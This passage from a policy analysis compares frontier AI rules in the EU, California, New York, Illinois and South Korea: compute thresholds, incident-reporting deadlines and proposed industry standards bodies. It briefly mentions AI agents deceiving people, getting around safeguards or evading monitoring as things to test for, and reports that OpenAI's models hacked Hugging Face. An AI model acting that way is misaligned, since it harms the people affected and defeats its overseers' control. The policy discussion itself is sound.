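South Korea is harder to place because it seems to have borrowed from both the EU and the United States. In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the law as following the EU and Colorado. But Min writes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the government's draft decree did not echo the EU's approach, although many people had expected it to. The decree's threshold of 10^26 is the same as the American figure.

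CSIS has a reason to prefer co-evolution, because it is urging the American government not to dismiss the state laws as imported European rules. Still, the evidence mostly supports co-evolution as the explanation of why the laws look alike. But a company might follow EU rules everywhere because they are the strictest, and that would be a Brussels effect even if no legislature copied them.

### Two models in January 2027

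Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and has signed all of the EU's Code. On 4 January 2027 it releases two separate chatbots in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. It trained the first, model A, with 4 × 10^25 operations and the second, model B, with 2 × 10^26.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All duties for systemic-risk models | Same |
| California | None under SB 53 | Published framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports |
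| New York | None under RAISE | As in California, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement |
| Illinois | None under SB 315 | As in California, with a disclosure statement; framework and audit only from 2028 |
| South Korea | Notices and labels for generative AI | Same, plus safety duties if B meets two further conditions |

Model A needs a risk assessment and a model report in the EU, but the company could launch it in California without filing anything under SB 53. If the company prepares one version of A to release worldwide, the EU's rules will in practice determine how the company tests it.

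The developer has to start work on model B before the new year. METR (2026) notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release, so outside testers would need B by early December. The Code also calls for outside evaluation of a company's most capable models at least every six months after that. From 1 January, New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. Both states require the same information, including the company's offices, its main owners and three contacts, so the developer can prepare one file for both.

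One safety framework could also serve everywhere. It would need a section for the EU on harmful manipulation and a section for the states on crimes, such as extortion and theft, that a model commits on its own. The company would send the full version to the AI Office and publish a redacted one. All three states accept a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so the company could publish them that way from the start.

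A single framework has a legal drawback, because California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework. If the published document includes promises about model A, an attorney general might try to enforce those too, although A is not a frontier model under either state's law. The company could avoid this dispute by stating which promises apply only in Europe, or by keeping separate documents, as Anthropic does.

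South Korea is the only place where the company can't tell whether the safety duties cover model B, because the compute threshold alone doesn't determine coverage. The ministry issued guidelines on the safety duties in January 2026, but its formal notice on how to carry them out was still a draft on 24 August. BSA, the software industry association, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026) to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the law.

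### One breach, five sets of deadlines

On Monday 18 January, the developer's security staff discover that intruders have copied model B's weights, but nobody has been hurt. Under the Code, the company has five days to report the theft to the AI Office. It does not have to report it to any of the three states yet, because all three count stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same wording as California's law.

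At noon on Thursday 21 January, the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient died as a result. The states' deadlines now start. None of their definitions requires the death to have happened in the state.

| | What starts the clock | Report due for the theft alone | Report due for the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Awareness that the model was involved | 23 January | 31 January |
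| California | Discovery of the incident | None | 5 February |
| New York | A determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | None | Noon, 24 January |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | None | Noon, 24 January |
| South Korea, under a draft notice | A serious incident | 25 January, if B is covered | 28 January, if B is covered |

These dates are based on deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and seven days in the South Korean draft described by the law firm Baker Botts. If the attack still put patients in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three US states would require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

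The Code has four deadlines, depending on the harm:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. So if the attack had permanently wrecked the hospital's systems, the developer might have to report to the AI Office by 23 January. These deadlines come from the Code, while the AI Act requires only a report "without undue delay". A developer that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline, though it could sensibly plan around the Code's.

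New York's shorter deadline was a late compromise. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only confirmed incidents. Legislators insisted on 72 hours and on requiring a report once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and Illinois later adopted both. CSIS mistakenly gives the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days, so a developer that relied on its summary could report up to 12 days late.

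### One procedure for all the deadlines

The developer could meet every deadline by following the strictest rule on each point:

1. Record the time when anyone on the staff first has good reason to suspect that a model was involved in an incident, and start every clock then.
2. Decide within 24 hours whether anyone is in imminent danger, and if so alert the emergency authorities.
3. Within 48 hours, prepare one initial report and send it to every regulator that requires one.
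4. Update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The developer would base the initial report on the Code, which calls for more information than the states do. This includes the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, according to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For the states, the developer would add why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it arose from internal use. A report written after two days will probably contain mistakes, but all three states let a developer file an amended one.

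This procedure solves the timing problem, but the company still has to decide whether to tell the states about a theft that has hurt nobody. If it reports the theft early, without being required to, a journalist might be able to obtain the report through a public-records request. The states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from such requests, but a theft without injuries doesn't count as one, so the report would be protected only if another exemption applied.

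The company also can't know from the procedure what regulators will do with its report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain no such assurance.

The report may also draw attention to the company's security. The Code requires signatories to protect their models at least against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to 1 million euros. If such a group stole model B, the AI Office could argue that the company had broken its commitment, but the company would have a better defence if the thief were a foreign intelligence service. The company may not know who stole the model by the time the first report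 is due.

### What could reduce the duplication

Under *mutual recognition*, two governments accept each other's checks. For example, the AI Office might accept an audit done for Illinois, while Illinois accepted an outside evaluation done for the EU. No such agreement appears to cover frontier models, and one would be awkward to write because the two checks cover different things. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own procedures, while the EU's evaluators test the model itself. Illinois requires no check of model A, so there would be nothing to exchange for that model.

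Under *deemed compliance*, a government unilaterally treats a company as obeying its law if the company obeys specified equivalent rules. All three state laws allow this only for federal rules, so the developer's reporting to the EU does not count as compliance in New York.

Of the three clauses, California's and New York's cover only incident reporting. New York also requires a copy of each report sent to the federal government, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois's clause covers the whole act, but it applies only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A company that chooses to comply through the federal rule and then breaks that rule also breaks the state law.

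If Congress required incident reports within ten days, California could accept the federal report instead of its own, because the federal deadline would be stricter than its 15 days. New York and Illinois probably could not, because their deadline is 72 hours. A 48-hour federal deadline could work in all three states if the law also met Illinois's condition on audits. For now these clauses have little effect, because no federal statute on frontier AI exists. A federal regulation or guidance document could also qualify, but CAISI's voluntary testing agreements probably would not, because they mainly cover access to models.

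California has a similar provision for its definitions. In its yearly recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must consider the thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes (AGORA's copy of the law). If legislators follow the recommendations, the thresholds could eventually move closer together.

*Common technical standards* would let different laws refer to the same test. The EU gives legal weight to its own harmonised standards, while the American laws require developers only to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is available now, but it covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no pass mark for model capabilities such as hacking.

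A shared incident form would be much easier to agree on. California, New York and Illinois already ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use was involved. They could accept a single form without changing their laws, although California would still allow 12 more days than the other two to send it.

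## Can rules stay stable while the technology changes?

Governments that agree on a shared form or definition still have to decide how long to keep it. Developers want rules that last but, as Anthropic has argued, don't tie them to old methods. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law that had been in force for less than eight months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

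### Rules and standards

The usual starting point is *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis by the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). It distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know the number before they set out, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to write, since someone has to determine the right number in advance. Standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who later judge them.

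Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. The EU's Code of Practice is far more detailed than a compute threshold, but it is still largely a standard on acceptable risk because developers set their own risk tiers.

The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is also a standard. Legislators could write it in 2024 without foreseeing how AI agents would behave in 2026, and they don't have to rewrite it whenever a new danger appears. But it leaves developers to decide before launch how many safeguards are enough. A compute threshold is a rule that an engineer can apply with a short calculation, but legislators have to pick the number and keep checking that it still makes sense.

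A precise rule is most worth writing when many people will use it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which counts in favour of standards, but each company can lose a great deal by misjudging what a standard will require. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* analyses a regulator that sets its requirement after companies have acted. The regulator can learn from what they did and choose a better requirement, but companies that misjudged it must pay to adjust. Standards therefore look better when adjusting is cheap.

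How hard it is for frontier AI developers to adjust depends on the duty. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable within the 18 days of its dispute with the Commerce Department, but rebuilding a data centre's security after a training run would take much longer. This suggests using a standard for the safeguards around a finished model and a precise rule for whatever a company must settle before training, such as whether the law covers it and how well it must protect the weights. The EU has a precise rule for coverage, but for security the Act requires only an "adequate" level.

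### How a compute threshold ages

The threshold of 10^26 operations was always a rough proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research shows that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly wanted the threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

A threshold based on training computation works as long as that computation largely determines what a model can do. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about a question before answering. Its answers improve when it uses more computing power for this reasoning, which a training threshold doesn't count. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost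 certainly would not have covered it.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two years before. The 10^26 figure dates from 2023, before that change.

The clearest evidence that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations has become outdated came on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The operation count includes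 reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. These models therefore fall below the threshold even though SB 53 counts later training.

Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and SB 53 does not require a transparency report for them. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, thinks training the Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. But if all of Anthropic's future models stayed below the threshold, it would no longer have a legal duty to report on each new one, even though the law had not changed.

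The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of these models. It may not cover all of them, since many, Kaplan adds, used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Outsiders have trouble checking how much compute was used to train a model. Nesov earlier estimated that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. If the new estimate is right, a regulator relying on the earlier one would have wrongly placed those models above California's threshold. The CSIS count of models above each threshold also relies on outside estimates, so it may be too high or too low.

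Nesov guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 cut the operations needed to reach a given ability to about a third. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10^26, the threshold in California's law. If a threefold gain came every year, the same ability would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. At that rate, lowering California's threshold tenfold to match Europe's would offset about 2.1 years of progress (log 10 ÷ log 3), and the same problem could return before the end of the decade.

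backslashN argued that Kaplan's figure is also a problem for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a cluster too small to attract attention might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody in the thread claims to know.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because more ordinary companies can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks, the former White House adviser, attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. He argued that its threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly worry that a regulator with few experts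 would spend its time on models no longer at the frontier.

No single threshold can fix both problems. Raising it would exempt those companies but also more of the efficient, dangerous models, while lowering it would cover more of both.

Even measuring training computation is getting harder. Developers once used about 99 per cent of it for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count computation used to generate training data or to repeat part of a run that failed.

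A hypothetical training run requires 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer repeats 1.5 × 10^25 of them after a crash and uses another 10^25 to generate training data. If both extras count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and California's law applies. If either one doesn't count, the total stays below the law's threshold. Two states with identical thresholds could count these operations differently, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps it below.

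### What could replace the compute threshold

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed another measure in November 2026. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better.

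Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the evaluation settings differed. Companies also calculate loss on different datasets, so a law would first have to specify a common one.

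Radar Digital also cites an estimate by METR that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers disagree about why, so a legislature that adopted loss as a trigger now would be relying on a measure that experts can't yet interpret. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

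Anthropic would rather directly measure what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does. These tests come much closer to the danger lawmakers care about. But a developer can't know the results before it trains the model, so it can't tell in advance whether the law will apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that frontier regulation should help the public and officials understand dangerous abilities before they clearly emerge. A law that applied only after a test found these abilities would come too late for that.

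A regulator can also designate models one by one, as the European Commission may do for models below its threshold. In Kaplow's terms, this adds a standard to a rule. Officials can settle most cases with little effort by applying the threshold, and they use their judgement on the few it misses. This seems a sensible compromise, although the developers of those few models get little warning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. The rules might apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passes a threshold. American law already regulates whole companies in insurance and finance, where risky products change quickly. A company knows its budget before training starts, and it would still be covered if it invented a better algorithm. This approach also suits dangers not tied to any one model, such as the theft of a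 new algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

Three hypothetical models show how the triggers differ. Model P is a leading model with dangerous hacking abilities, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations by a large company that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. Model Q is just as good at hacking, but a start-up with a $60 million budget trained it with 8 × 10^24 operations. Model R is mediocre and harmless, although the company that made Model P trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations.

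| Trigger | P | Q | R | Can the developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company spends over $1 billion on AI research | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of hacking ability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Designation by a regulator | If officials choose | If officials choose | If officials choose | No |

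The spending trigger and the 10^25 threshold give the same results here, but they would soon diverge. If better algorithms let the large company build P's successor with 6 × 10^24 operations, the model would fall below the compute threshold, but the company would still be above the spending trigger.

Neither trigger covers the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan can fairly reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that only five to ten American companies build them. But if dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper, a spending trigger will also become outdated, though probably more slowly. Lawyers would also have to define AI research, or the trigger might cover a carmaker with a large budget for driverless cars.

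Anthropic (2026) combines the two approaches in its Advanced AI Framework, with one condition on compute and another on revenue or research spending. If the bill that Sacks attacked has the same two conditions, his objection is much weaker, because few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. But the compute condition still becomes outdated, because the large company would escape the law with its 6 × 10^24 successor, however dangerous that model was. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute over time and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

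### Ways to plan for change

Any of these triggers may need revising, but legislators can at least tell developers when and how that will happen. With a *scheduled review*, developers know the date in advance but not the result. California's first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due four weeks after Kaplan's article, but legislators can ignore them. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, after consulting industry, academics and civil society.

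*Delegated updating* lets an agency make the change itself. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make this necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three. A developer therefore gets some warning, but perhaps not enough to redesign a training run it has already paid for.

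The EU's Code is easier to change. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions, particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for them. A developer that built its procedures around the 2025 text has to keep watching for a new version.

Anthropic also wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards on an agency's power to write rules, to limit its discretion. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a more basic doubt about compute thresholds. An expert agency could update a threshold as often as it liked, but compute itself is becoming a less reliable measure of danger.

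*Transition periods* protect existing models when rules change. The EU gave developers two extra years to comply for models on the market before August 2025. If California cut its training-compute threshold to 10^25 operations, around fifteen more models would cross it at once, according to CSIS. Legislators could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to models whose training starts after a certain date.

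However, it is not always obvious when a model is new. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pretraining the same models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. A transition rule would have to specify whether that counts as an old model or a new one. Legislators could borrow the test that the Commission's guidelines use for customers who modify a model, which is whether the added training compute exceeds about one third of the original. A developer that added 4 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would then have a new model, because the addition is 44 per cent of the original.

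An *expiry date* forces legislators to look at a law again, but it can leave developers unsure which rules will come next. By the third year of the freeze on state laws in the draft Great American AI Act, a developer would have been training models for release after the freeze ended, under rules that nobody had written yet. The uncertainty is smaller if the law continues unless somebody acts. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold, for example, lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object.

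### "Stop the clock" and the Digital Omnibus

The largest test of the EU's timetable concerned rules that mostly apply to companies other than frontier developers. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The open letter that Mistral's chief executive signed in July 2025, known as the call to "stop the clock", asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models.

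The Commission publicly refused within days, but that November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), certain high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, so Mistral's customers that build high-risk products got more time, but Mistral got no extension for its own models.

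The case for the delay is that the technical standards meant to explain the high-risk rules were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the rules meant and then pay to correct their mistakes. Standards in Kaplow's sense work worst in that situation. The new dates are also fixed, so companies don't have to guess when a standards committee will finish. But the delay settles only when the rules apply. If the technical standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will again have to guess what the rules require.

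The main objection is that the delay penalised companies that had prepared. Suppose two firms sell recruitment software. One spends 2 million euros to be ready by August 2026, while the other spends nothing and hopes for a postponement. The second firm keeps its money for another 16 months, and some of the first firm's spending is wasted if the eventual technical standards differ from what it expected. Next time both firms may wait. Officials would then find hardly anyone ready, which is the best argument for postponing again.

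The objection is stronger because the decision came so late. A careful company couldn't stop preparing until the amendment was law, which was less than a week before the original deadline. Adopting the same delay a year earlier would have given companies as much extra time and cost the prepared ones much less. The damage is smaller for frontier developers because the EU kept the date that applied to them. But they also saw the Commission rule out a pause and then propose one about four months later, so the next campaign for a delay will be harder to dismiss.

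## Would the standards bodies that developers propose make rules more predictable?

Legislators can avoid rewriting a law for every new kind of model if they leave the tests to a specialist body. In June and July 2026 the heads of three leading developers each proposed such an arrangement, based on existing institutions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the American aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI named several international examples, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

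### Amodei's power to block

In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, Amodei wrote that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should have to be tested and audited, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The rules would cover four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

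Under the framework, a developer would publish a report on the risks of its models at least every six months. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

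Anthropic lists four situations in which a government agency could act:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, could not act on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike.

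Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay to 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable. That directive would have violated nearly all of these limits, because officials acted without a court or a published evaluation and gave the company no details.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wanted most of its board members to be independent and hoped it could start work before the end of 2026.

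The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for whether agents deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

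### Altman's international forum

Altman made his proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as wanting a US-led forum that sets standards, provides impartial analysis of what models can do, and makes the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios describes this as a certification system that uses access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

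| | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large developers with models above 10^25 operations | Any model that reaches set benchmark scores | Countries and companies that take part |
| Who tests | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Technical experts at the forum |
| Who decides | An agency or a court, on listed grounds | The developer at first, later the body | The forum |
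| Legal force | A statute | None at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Access for those who follow the rules |
| Funding | Developers, perhaps through a common fund, or government | Mostly industry | SiliconANGLE's account gives no source |
| Route to other countries | A coalition of democracies with compatible rules | American tests that grow into shared standards | International from the start |

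### A model that fails a week before launch

Suppose a developer gives a model to testers on 30 January 2027 and plans to launch it on 1 March. On 22 February, after customers have signed contracts, the testers find that people with no training in biology can use the model to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer whose model failed the test could still launch it. He describes no penalty and does not require anyone to publish the result. In the compulsory stage, the developer would have to wait, but he does not say how long a second test would take or whether the company could appeal. If each test took 30 days, a company that added filters and resubmitted its model on 8 March could launch on 7 April if the model passed, while another failure would delay the launch into May.

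A broker that FINRA penalises can appeal inside the organisation, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. Hassabis could copy that route, though an appeal that takes months would do little for a company that plans to launch in a week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a body like FINRA works for AI. How the body treats a failed test is surely one of the most important of those choices.

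Anthropic's framework might not stop the launch either. Its text is milder than Axios's summary, which describes a power to block a release immediately, "from Day 1". An evaluator would review the company's regular risk report, but the framework doesn't require the company to wait for a review before each launch. The fourth ground for action applies to models "as deployed", so the agency might have to wait until the model was public before acting. The framework as drafted is closer to grounding an aircraft that already carries passengers than to the inspection before the first flight that the aviation comparison suggests. A business that built a product on the model in the first week after launch could lose access to the model a week later.

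Altman's forum would presumably refuse to approve the model. But losing access to frontier technology penalizes those who buy it, and this company makes its own. The refusal would hurt the company only if member countries closed their markets to the model, which would require national laws.

### The other tests of predictability

A developer could check before training whether Anthropic's thresholds would cover it, but could not do so with Hassabis's benchmarks. However, the benchmarks would also cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

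Hassabis expects the body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually to keep some of them secret, so that companies can't train their models to pass. Both practices are sensible for safety, but a developer that starts training in January and launches in October could face three revisions before launch, and it could not check its model against the secret tests in advance. The body could reduce the problem by publishing its pass marks and judging each model under the tests in force on the day of submission.

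Anthropic's plan sets no numerical threshold for "significant risk", so two honest evaluators could disagree about the same model. Anthropic worries that companies will seek out the most lenient evaluator and suggests that the government could assign highly rated ones at random. Random assignment would make the result more trustworthy but a little harder for the developer to predict, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff.

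If Hassabis's 30 days are a maximum, they are the most useful promise on timing in the three plans. However, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would set no upper limit. Hassabis also gives no date for the compulsory stage, which he says "could quickly follow". Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, asking for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. Bengio wants this for safety reasons, but a developer planning its 2028 models would want it too.

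None of the plans would by itself make rules consistent between jurisdictions. Anthropic wants only narrow preemption, and obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Kahn thinks other countries might eventually rely on an American frontier test, as many drug regulators already rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. Until they did, the test would be one more requirement on top of the EU's.

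Amodei expects his own proposal to become outdated. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and would then need harsher rules. He also warns, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary policy, that a rigid list of requirements can lead a company to devote 95 per cent of its compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. This is a good argument for letting the tests change, but a legislature could still set a fixed procedure for changing them, including who may change a test and how much notice developers get.

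### From Évian to the end of 2026

Company heads proposed a global standards forum to governments on 17 June 2026, at a lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman spoke first among the executives, who included Amodei, Hassabis and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, a body he once chaired that the G20 countries created in response to the financial crisis. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

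Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that countries and companies had been "coalescing" around a forum for democracies, whose standards could help secure continued access to frontier models. The Fable directive was five days old, so foreign leaders had an obvious reason to be interested. But Lehane was describing support for his own company's idea, and the summit's results were modest. Tanner and colleagues list nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but mention no new forum. The other AI discussions centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

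The US government then considered a body like the one Hassabis wanted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (20 July 2026). Kahn adds that the SEC would have overseen it, because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed the plan, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

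In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would set rules for testing before release and for incident reports, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

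The plan keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops the compulsory membership that makes FINRA effective. American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. Without a similar law, a developer that failed the new authority's tests could leave. The planners did not expect the authority to cover Meta at first.

FINRA has a mixed record even with legal backing. Kahn cites the consultancy SLCG, which found that FINRA labelled no firms as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency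 cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Developers have reason to share his worry about White House control after the events of June, but an independent agency subject to court review would also address it.

OpenAI has also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards into specific criteria that assessors in different countries can use. Appia cannot compel anyone to use these criteria, but a developer would save real work if regulators in Brussels and Illinois accepted evidence in the same format. The regulators could do that without a new institution.

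The newest step is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for standards on controlling models and for reviews by their boards. The group is wider than the one behind the standards authority, but the order is odd because the auditors may start work before the companies have settled the standards.

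### "Pacing the Frontier"

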